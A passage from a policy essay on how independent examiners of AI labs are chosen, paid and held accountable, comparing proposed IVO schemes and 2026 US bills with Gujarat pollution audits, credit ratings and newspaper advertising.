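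4. **The evidence.** The IVO can request information from the tutoring company and from the lab that made the underlying model. If either refuses, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the evidence still does not turn up, the IVO can report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by withholding records.
5. **The payment.** The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures.
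6. **The appeal.** The company can fix a problem and ask for a retest, or dispute the finding before a panel of other IVOs. Unresolved disputes stay on the record.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- core examinations
- a protected reserve for repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings
- grants for shared methods, training and new IVOs
- public reporting of overall results
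- administration and oversight

The protected reserve is a particularly good idea because neither the companies nor the original examiner could veto how the administrator used it. After the Hugging Face attack, such a reserve could have paid for someone to look beyond the one week that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine.

Only the company and the designation body would routinely get the full report. If the company had to correct something, the relevant regulator or court would also see the report. A panel hearing a dispute would receive the parts relevant to that dispute. The tutoring company would learn how the lab's model performs in its product, but not the lab's trade secrets. The public would get anonymous findings combined from many examinations, plus a formal statement of each examination's scope, overall result and limits.

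A bad result would not stop anyone from selling the tutor. Kalkar and colleagues treat an IVO's findings as evidence, and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to respond. They also admit that most of the bodies in their design do not exist yet.

Another proposal would have avoided the wait for legislation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that frontier companies voluntarily pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would each stop assessing a given company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money.

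Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Even $10 million would buy about ten AAL-2 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, so a large lab has little reason to object to the cost.

Independent inspection has started voluntarily before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that grew into the TÜV, which now checks cars and medical devices. But those entrepreneurs had good reason to fear that their own boilers would explode, while a lab may fear bad publicity more than the fault an assessor finds. If funding were voluntary, a lab could stop contributing after a damaging report, and its competitors might then question their own contributions, whereas a compulsory fee would require them all to keep paying.

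### What the laws require

American legislators have adopted parts of this view, but mostly not the part about funding. A question mark in the table means that the answer is inferred, usually because the measure seems to give the job to nobody else.

| Measure | Is examination compulsory? | Who picks the examiner? | Who pays? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | No | The company | The company may | No required findings about companies |
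| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No (?), but auditors must register by 2029 | The company (?) | The company (?) | The register of auditors (?) |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | No | The state approves up to five IVOs, and the company chooses one (?) | The company (?) | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | The developer (?) | The developer (?) | Unclear |
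| FRONTIER Act, federal bill of July 2026 | Yes, for large and very large developers | The developer, for the yearly audit | The developer may, for the yearly audit | Safety frameworks, and perhaps redacted assessments |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The company (?) | The company (?) | Unclear |

California's SB 813 creates a state licence for IVOs but does not require any company to use one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The bill therefore keeps the client-pays model and adds a licence. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but it need not report what it found at any company. The state has until January 2028 to set the licensing criteria.

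An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission on AI safety and had the state develop minimum standards, but amendments on 24 August removed both. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed those changes but still called a single-state framework premature. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, passed alongside the bill, sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an audit of catastrophic risks every year. Kalkar and colleagues note that the auditors must be "financially independent" from frontier companies, but that the law specifies no authority to approve them. If developers hire their own auditors, the effect of the independence requirement will depend largely on whether the audit fee counts as a financial tie.

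The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to check that they follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the audit.

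Federally licensed IVOs would also assess developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, twice a year according to Kalkar and colleagues. An earlier draft, reported by Cybersecurity Dive in June, required developers to "retain a licensed IVO", which suggests that they would choose from a list. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. This power to suspend comes closest to the slaughterhouse inspector's. But the bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced.

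On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord may bring in outside auditors sooner than Illinois does, but a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. Kalkar and colleagues also fear that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent verification, much as credit ratings lost their meaning before the 2008 crisis.

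### Who would control the licences

Companies have more reason to influence a body that licenses every examiner than to influence any single evaluator. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers understand the systems, but they would also advise on the rules for people who examine their employers. Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft safety bill.

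Politicians could misuse the licences too. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would grant and revoke them. An administration friendly to the labs could approve lenient examiners, while a hostile one could find a reason to revoke the licence of an IVO whose findings embarrassed it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board overseeing the auditors of American public companies. Government would approve its standards, but several countries could appoint and remove its directors, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing. The body could have a second auditor repeat an audit to check the conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues rely more on dividing the work so that no single institution both makes the rules and applies them. Both ideas would make capture harder, but someone would still have to choose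 the first directors, and governments that compete over AI may not agree on them.

### Whether there are enough examiners

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. Labs can usually pay them more than an auditor can. Many of these experts also own shares in a lab, often a privately held one, so they may be unable to sell quickly.

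Freedman and Hadfield reply that the talent already exists, at METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms, but that no system requires and rewards the work. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine an accountant's experience of auditing with a security tester's skills and an academic's knowledge. His paper adds that experts with shares could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has none, and that universities could supply many more people after some training.

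This argument is convincing for AAL-1 audits, which outside evaluators already do. It is much less convincing for deeper audits, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the field could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest levels. Requiring deeper audits by law too early would probably result in rushed work by unqualified firms, so Illinois's start date of 2028 looks sensible.

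The threat of losing a licence might shrink the supply of IVOs further. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to be thorough, but also a reason to avoid the riskiest labs or to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the most serious one harder to notice.

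### Confidential reports and protection from lawsuits

The public might learn less about some incidents under a compulsory system than it has from a voluntary investigation. Anyone can read METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, except for the parts OpenAI redacted. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the full version of such a report would go to OpenAI and the designation body, and the public would get a formal statement. The anonymous findings would add little, because there are so few frontier labs that the findings would have to be vague to stay anonymous.

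Defenders can say that labs will share more if they know their secrets are safe, and that a regulator with the full report can act on it. The public statement would also have to give the overall result, so a lab could not completely hide a failure. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an auditor confirm that any public summary is fair and an arbitrator settle disputes over what a company may remove. These safeguards are worth having, but readers would still have to trust a regulator to act on details they cannot see.

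Passing could also help a company in court. Connecticut offers companies verified by an IVO what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. In California lawsuits over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury might easily give an AAL-1 audit more weight than it deserves, since its auditors would have relied so much on the company's word.

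Supporters of legal protection see it as a way to persuade companies to accept audits that no law requires. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. California's wording seems a fair compromise, because the injured person can still argue that the audit was poor. If audits are compulsory, a lab doesn't need legal protection as a reward for agreeing to one. The case for protection is better in a voluntary scheme, but there the company can usually choose its own auditor, so the protection may go to companies that picked a lenient one.

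## Whom each body answers to

Supporters of all five approaches want monitors to serve the public, but they disagree about how much power the public needs over them. Those who favour movement-run or member-owned bodies think the people a monitor serves should control it. Those who favour donor-funded watchdogs, embedded evaluators or licensed examiners generally think it is enough that someone can check the monitor's work.

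This disagreement resembles the distinction between two models of accountability in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005). Under the participation model, people with power answer to those their actions affect, while under the delegation model they answer to those who entrusted them with it.

Under the delegation model, the World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it. Under the participation model, it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change. The bank's officials complain that campaign groups answer to nobody, while the campaigners complain that the bank does not answer to the people it affects. A lab and a watchdog can easily have the same argument, in which the lab asks who elected the watchdog and the watchdog asks what say the public has over the lab.

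In both models, people are held accountable after they act, and Grant and Keohane distinguish this from checks that prevent an action. By that distinction, an Indymedia centre that blocked a grant was using a check, and so is a lab that redacts a report before publication.

### Five bodies compared

A question mark in the table marks an inference, usually from how similar organisations work.

| Body | Who appoints and removes leaders | Who sets the agenda | Which records are open | How it corrects errors | What a dissatisfied member of the public can do |
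|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indymedia | Nobody formally; volunteers decide by consensus | Anyone who posts; volunteers choose the features | The newswire, open meetings and some email discussions (?) | Readers comment; volunteers moderate | Post a rival report, or join a collective and block its decisions |
| Pacifica | Members elect 11 of the 15 national directors; the board hires the executive director (?) | Station staff and managers, overseen by the boards (?) | Accounts, bylaws, election reports | Station managers decide (?); the broadcasting regulator can reprimand Pacifica | Become a member and vote, or complain to the regulator |
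| The Midas Project | Its board (?) | Its staff (?) | Its rules on donations and most of its evidence | Its staff decide (?) | Check its claims against the companies' documents |
| METR | Its board (?) | METR, within limits it agrees with each lab | Its public reports and funding rules, but little of the labs' evidence | METR decides (?) | Criticise its reports without seeing most of the evidence |
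| An IVO under SB 813 | Its owners or board (?); the state grants its licence | The company and the IVO agree on the work (?) | Its yearly report on methods and funding (?), but not necessarily its findings | Unclear | Complain to the state (?), or dispute the quality of an audit in a lawsuit |

Pacifica is the only one of the five whose public can vote its leaders out, although listeners must become members first and few of them vote. Newcomers to Indymedia get more power sooner, because anyone who joins a collective can block its decisions, but they have no leader to dismiss. Grant and Keohane point out that keeping some distance between those who govern and those who judge them makes it clear whom to blame and ensures that the judges took no part in the decision. Indymedia lacks that distance, because a reader who joins a collective out of dislike for its coverage becomes partly responsible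 for what it publishes next.

The Midas Project gives its readers no vote, but they can check most of what it says. If it reports that a lab has deleted a promise, anyone with the old and new versions of the page can confirm this in a few minutes. Nobody outside METR and the lab can check the conclusions METR draws from confidential transcripts.

Giving METR voting members would not solve this problem. If it had 40,000 of them, they would not have seen the transcripts either. Members who suspected that METR had played down a finding about a lab would have to decide whether to dismiss its leaders on suspicion alone.

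Kalkar and colleagues would have the body that licenses IVOs check their work, since the checker needs access to the evidence. It would review a random sample of evaluations, some of the most consequential ones, and cases that drew a credible complaint. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work. A member of the public could prompt a review by complaining, without seeing any confidential information.

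A monitor's members should not control its findings. Grant and Keohane give judges as an example of people who hold delegated power but have a duty to resist those who appointed them if obeying would mean bending the law. The same reasoning applies to a monitor whose members or donors want a particular verdict on a lab.

It is harder to say who delegated power to an AI monitor. Grant and Keohane note that nongovernmental organisations often gain influence without authorisation from any representative body, and nobody appointed METR or the Midas Project to act for the public. Under the delegation model, METR would answer to the donors who gave it money and the labs that gave it access, which are the companies it is supposed to watch.

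Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding an organisation to account: orders from superiors, supervision by another organisation, control of its budget, the courts, the market, the judgement of its peers, and its wider reputation. METR's donors can cut its budget. Other evaluators can criticise its methods, and this peer judgement is probably the most useful of the seven for catching mistakes. Most members of the public can affect only METR's reputation. An IVO under SB 813 answers to a state agency, but it may also have a paying client who can take the next contract elsewhere.

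### Whose harms come first

The difficulty with the participation model is deciding who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol would be entitled to take part in OPEC's deliberations. An AI model might affect a job applicant it rejects, a worker who labels its training data and, if it helps somebody make a biological weapon, billions of people who have never used it. A monitor has to decide which of these people to serve first.

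The argument for starting with catastrophic risks is strong. Nobody can undo a pandemic, so a monitor has to find the danger beforehand. Much of the evidence is inside a handful of labs, and very few people have the skills to examine it. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool may at least be able to complain to a regulator or go to court. A dangerous flaw in a frontier model can spread to every product that uses it, so examining the model also helps protect ordinary users.

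Brundage and colleagues make a related argument for concentrating on the leading developers. They say that frontier AI is becoming critical infrastructure but gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The audits they propose would also cover harms from wide use, so focusing on frontier labs need not mean looking only for catastrophes.

Kalkar and colleagues object that the current approach confuses the companies a monitor examines with the people who need its findings. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. These organisations need to know how a tool affects their staff and customers, which a test of the underlying model may not reveal. The same model might draft emails for one employer and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the screening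 needs independent examination.

They also give an example from Michigan that weakens the argument about complaints and courts. The state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company to answer requests for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency did not provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which hindered later audits. If a state auditor could not get good evidence about the system, someone who had lost benefits because of it would probably have had even more trouble getting it.

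The two schemes on Kalkar and colleagues' list that make examination mandatory, Illinois's annual audits and the proposed FRONTIER Act, both focus on catastrophic risks. Connecticut's voluntary pilot lets the state set standards for risks and harms more generally. An Ohio bill would let each IVO choose the risks it assesses, giving a small group of experts a lot of control over whose problems get attention. Kalkar and colleagues think legislators should choose the risks, which seems right because voters can at least remove legislators.

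Anthropic's draft bill sets a particularly high bar for government action. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If a faulty benefits system wrongly withheld $5,000 from each of 300,000 families, the bill would not apply, because their $1.5 billion loss would not have come from any of those three dangers.

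A high threshold is easier to justify for government intervention than for choosing what monitors examine. A government might reasonably want evidence of a catastrophe before blocking a model, but still want someone to check whether a benefits system works.

Kalkar and colleagues would decide which systems need independent examination partly by how severe and how reversible the possible harm is. Those criteria place biological weapons near the top. Kalkar and colleagues therefore disagree with people who put catastrophes first mainly about how much else to examine.

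Specialists in biological weapons are scarce, so it makes sense to send them to frontier labs first. Their scarcity does not justify leaving classrooms and benefits offices out of a licensing system, because they would not be the best people to examine an AI tutor anyway. Money is a more serious constraint, since the same dollar can pay for either kind of work. The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose could reserve part of its budget for each, though people would then argue about the shares.

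Both sides also have professional interests. An expert in catastrophic risk benefits if lawmakers pay for catastrophic risk evaluations. Two members of Kalkar's four-author team organise FRAME, a project that develops ways to test AI in real use. A broader remit for IVOs would create more demand for that work.

### Taking part and having a say

Monitors can serve people who face everyday harms by including them in the testing. Kalkar and colleagues describe a proposal by their co-author Gabriella Waters for test teams that include disabled people, disability rights advocates and accessibility experts. The teams would try out AI tools in the homes, workplaces and public spaces where people use them. A blind tester could discover, for example, that an app misreads the dose on a medicine bottle when the label is curved.

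Taking part in a test does not necessarily give anyone power over it. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing tasks, data or languages from setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score the results. They found this division even between governments. Kenya's institute designed tasks for an international exercise but has no documented role in running the models.

The blind tester would have much more influence if she could help decide that an app fails if it misreads a dose. If someone else writes the scoring rules, her discovery might only lower an average by a fraction of a point. Helping to write the rules would also be more useful to her than voting for the monitor's board, since that vote might come once a year and cover dozens of other subjects.

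### What the polls can settle

In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if the standards slowed development, according to Kalkar and colleagues. About nine in ten supported guardrails of some kind.

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's verification bill, reported in December 2025 that its research found 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% called them an important first step. It also found that 56% trusted independent experts to develop the guardrails.

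Fathom promotes independent checking of AI, so it benefits from favourable poll results. Its sponsorship does not make the results false, but wording can strongly affect answers when people are hearing about an idea for the first time. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* says that awareness of independent AI assurance is limited, which suggests that many respondents were reacting mainly to the pollster's description. "Independent experts will check AI for safety" sounds better than "AI companies may choose and pay a licensed examiner", though both could describe an IVO under SB 813.

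The Quinnipiac result is more convincing because the university does not sponsor a verification bill and the question mentioned a cost. But the question was about standards, not who should enforce them, so someone who wants the state to inspect labs and someone who wants listeners to elect a watchdog's board could both have said yes.

The 56% figure is mild evidence that people would accept experts they do not control. But a monitor cannot learn from it whether those people would rather have the monitor look for biological weapons or unfair hiring tools.

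### Shared friends and shared beliefs

Experts who choose their own priorities may choose ones similar to their friends'. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the labs' employees. The two groups know each other professionally and socially and often think about AI's dangers in similar ways. Bogen and her co-authors worry that this could create a "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny of evaluators and their findings.

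The New York Post made a cruder version of this charge after Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, traced METR's roots to key figures in effective altruism and linked the movement to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's origins are relevant to its independence, but its staff's supposed views on open borders and pronouns, which the article also mentions, are irrelevant to whether it can assess a lab fairly.

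*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR takes no money from the labs.

Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks its disclosure understates the problem. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing, and he believes METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed similar rules. This standard is reasonable for individuals, but it is less clear that a whole organisation should withdraw because some of its staff have friends at a lab, if others could do the work.

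METR acknowledges the friendships and the shared building, but that does not show that it has softened any finding. Its critical findings about Anthropic and other labs are some evidence that it has not, though they might have been harsher without these ties.

In a viral post, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund foundations that support METR, which then reviews Anthropic favourably, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos said it had not checked the claim, and reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive denied that the shares had literally gone to his organisation. Here too, even a complete record of the money would not show that METR's reviews were too kind, because that requires comparing the reviews with the evidence.

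Shared beliefs probably affect what evaluators look for more than how harshly they judge it. An evaluator who fears that AI will escape human control has good reason to search hard for signs of it, even at a friend's company, but may be much less likely to ask whether the company's model treats job applicants fairly. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where researchers found that bias can unintentionally influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue.

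Evaluators from labour or disability groups would also have their own friends and beliefs, so replacing one social circle with another would only change which problems they miss. A team drawn from several circles would be better, although it might take longer to agree on a report.

Kalkar and colleagues accept that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, where an evaluator who owns shares in a lab can step aside. To test evaluators' competence, they suggest mixing simulated cases into ordinary work without telling evaluators which cases are simulated. This could also help detect bias. If some of the simulated cases had planted flaws and carried different labs' names, a supervisor could see whether evaluators with friends at Anthropic missed more flaws in the cases labelled Anthropic.

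## Whether the source of money changes what is reported

Payments are easier to trace than friendships, and in a few industries researchers have also compared what examiners report when the examined company chooses and pays them with what they report when someone else does. The comparisons suggest that a company's money distorts reports most when the company can hire a different examiner after a bad report.

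### What honesty costs an examiner

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault at a lab that pays it. If it reports the fault, it is less likely to get the next contract. The expected cost of honesty is

(p_f − p_c) × V

where p_f is the chance that the lab renews the contract after a favourable report, p_c is the chance after a critical one, and V is the value of the next contract.

Hiding the fault can also cost the evaluator money, because somebody may find out. The expected cost of a false clean report is d × L, where d is the chance of detection and L is what the evaluator would then lose in fines, legal bills and income from future work.

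In a hypothetical case, a lab renews an evaluator's contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 40% of the time after a critical one. If the next contract is worth $4 million, an evaluator who honestly reports a problem loses $2 million on average. If a false favourable report has a 10% chance of being detected, and detection would cost the evaluator $10 million, lying loses only $1 million on average, so an evaluator who cared only about money would lie.

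Repeating some of the evaluator's tests would make lying cost more than telling the truth if it raised the chance of detection above 20%. If an administrator instead chose the evaluator at random every year, the lab's opinion of the last report would not affect who got the next contract. Then p_f would equal p_c, so honesty would cost nothing, while lying would still cost $1 million.

In this model, the size of a payment matters less than how the payer responds to bad news. A donor who gives $50,000 and leaves after any criticism gives the evaluator a financial reason to soften its report, while a company that pays $50 million and renews regardless of the findings does not.

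The model leaves out people's wish to be honest and treats bias as a deliberate choice. Some psychologists think that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If this were the only source of bias, changing how auditors are paid would do little good.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether the source of auditors' pay changes what they report. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

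Under the system's strict rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. That was usually less than the cost of taking the samples and testing them in a laboratory, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

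The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
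- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how truthful auditors were under each system.

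Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the smoke from their boilers. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that were low enough to pass without being so low that they attracted attention.

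Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. This is good evidence that the result didn't arise just because better auditors were keener to join the new system, and that auditors can be impartial under the right incentives.

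About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. This estimate is less certain than the findings on auditors, because it falls to about 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. However, Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

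The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator rarely took its harshest measures against plants slightly over the limit, but when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or had its power cut off in more than 70% of cases. The plants that cleaned up were therefore the ones that risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. An accurate report on an AI lab may likewise change little if nobody punishes what it reveals.

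Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the new system worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and surprise checks together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. The higher fee may also have helped, by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator banned them.

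When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar rise under the old one. The researchers did not randomise when the bonus began, so something else could have caused the rise, but the timing suggests that the bonus played a part. Weaker evidence suggests that a recent surprise check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks.

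The parts probably also depended on each other. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, auditors could still have won work by being known as lenient. If no one had checked their work, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing readings.

California's SB 813, which lets a company choose and pay its licensed verifier, looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. Companies in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors under the old system, and false reporting was widespread despite certificates and limits on repeat work. California may enforce its rules better, and a well-known evaluator has more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Surat. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation should matter more in markets with few auditors, but they think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without regulation.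 The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose is much closer to Gujarat's new system, because an administrator assigns the examiner and a reserve pays for repeat tests.

Some of the Gujarat design would be hard to copy at an AI lab. A college can measure a chimney's smoke ten days after an auditor did and expect a similar result, but an evaluator can repeat a test on an AI model only if the lab has kept that exact version. Judging whether a lab's staff would respond quickly enough to a warning is even harder to repeat, because it involves opinion and the staff may behave differently the second time.

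Assigning a new evaluator every year would also waste a lot of effort, because an outsider needs time to understand a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where auditors need time to learn the business. Longer assignments would keep the main benefit as long as the lab did not choose the next evaluator either.

The new system also did nothing about plants that submitted no audit. Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted none each year, although the regulator could have closed them for it. Some had shut down or thought they were exempt, but the dirtiest plants also had a reason not to submit one. A central fund for AI evaluations would face the same problem if a lab could skip an evaluation without a penalty.

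### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for its ratings of company bonds, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

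Higher ratings could still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compares agencies before and after they began charging issuers, and finds that they became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. For example, a company may tell an analyst about a promising product unknown to outsiders, and the analyst may be right to raise the company's rating.

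The two findings are compatible. An agency could learn more from its clients and also be too lenient with the most valuable ones. A lab might likewise show more to an evaluator it pays, and that evaluator's report could be better informed than an outsider's but also too generous.

Generous ratings did far more harm once the agencies were rating securities made from bundles of home loans. Kalkar and colleagues explain that a bank that could not get the top AAA rating from one agency could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an American panel that investigated the 2008 crisis, concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Panchuk (2011) reports in *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* that investors sold the securities in huge numbers when the agencies finally downgraded them in the summer of 2007. She adds that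 Senate investigators thought the agencies' fees had left them dependent on Wall Street firms for new business.

In the model's terms, a bank that sold many securities was a valuable client (a high V) and could easily go elsewhere after a bad rating (a low p_c). Detection was probably unlikely while house prices kept rising. S&P and Moody's eventually settled with the American government over inflated ratings (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025), but a penalty that comes years after the crash is a weak deterrent.

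Fees do not fully explain the inaccurate ratings. The commission also blamed excessive trust in mathematical models, so some analysts may have made honest mistakes. But research by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that at one agency the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. That difference would be surprising if the only problem had been a bad model that everyone trusted.

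In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings in advance. This stops a bank from refusing to pay for a rating it dislikes, but the bank can still take its next security to another agency. Similarly, an AI developer that has to pay an evaluator in advance can still take its next model to a different evaluator.

The next contract may also be for something other than an audit. Koivula and Tlaie point out that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. If an evaluator might later sell software, training or security advice to a lab, V should include those sales.

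Company money is much less dangerous if the company cannot choose who receives it. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but a company cannot take a rejected drug to a friendlier agency. Britain's financial regulator can order a bank to pay for an outside review and can appoint the reviewer itself. An agency funded by an industry's fees might still want to please the industry as a whole, but no single company can punish it by going elsewhere.

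Even public regulators can become too lenient when companies choose between them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the American government had let financial firms pick their preferred regulators, in what became "a race to the weakest supervisor". If a state licensed five AI verifiers and let each lab choose one, the verifiers could also become more lenient to attract labs, even if all five were competent at first.

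### Advertisers and licence fees

Money's influence on a newspaper is harder to detect. Nobody can check the paper's choice of stories against a second measurement, and a paper that writes little about a carmaker's faults may simply have readers who are not interested in cars.

Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, avoided this problem by studying American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls help to separate readers' interests from advertisers', because readers want to know if their brakes might fail, while carmakers would prefer less publicity. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that advertised with them more regularly. The study is much better evidence than MediaJustice's parallel with cigarette advertising, because it compares how newspapers treated the same kind of event at different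 companies.

AI companies now pay some publishers to license their articles. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a newspaper earns $5 million a year from such a deal, and that an investigation damaging to the company would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 80%. Even without hearing from the company, an editor could work out that the investigation would have an expected cost of $500,000, enough to pay several reporters.

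Licensing a newspaper's archive to an AI company may threaten the newspaper's independence less than a grant of the same size, because the company gets something it needs. If it cannot easily replace the archive, it may renew the licence despite bad coverage. A company that gives a newsroom a grant for training or new equipment loses little by stopping. Licensing can also make coverage more critical, since a publisher that wants a higher price for its archive might gain from harsher stories about AI companies.

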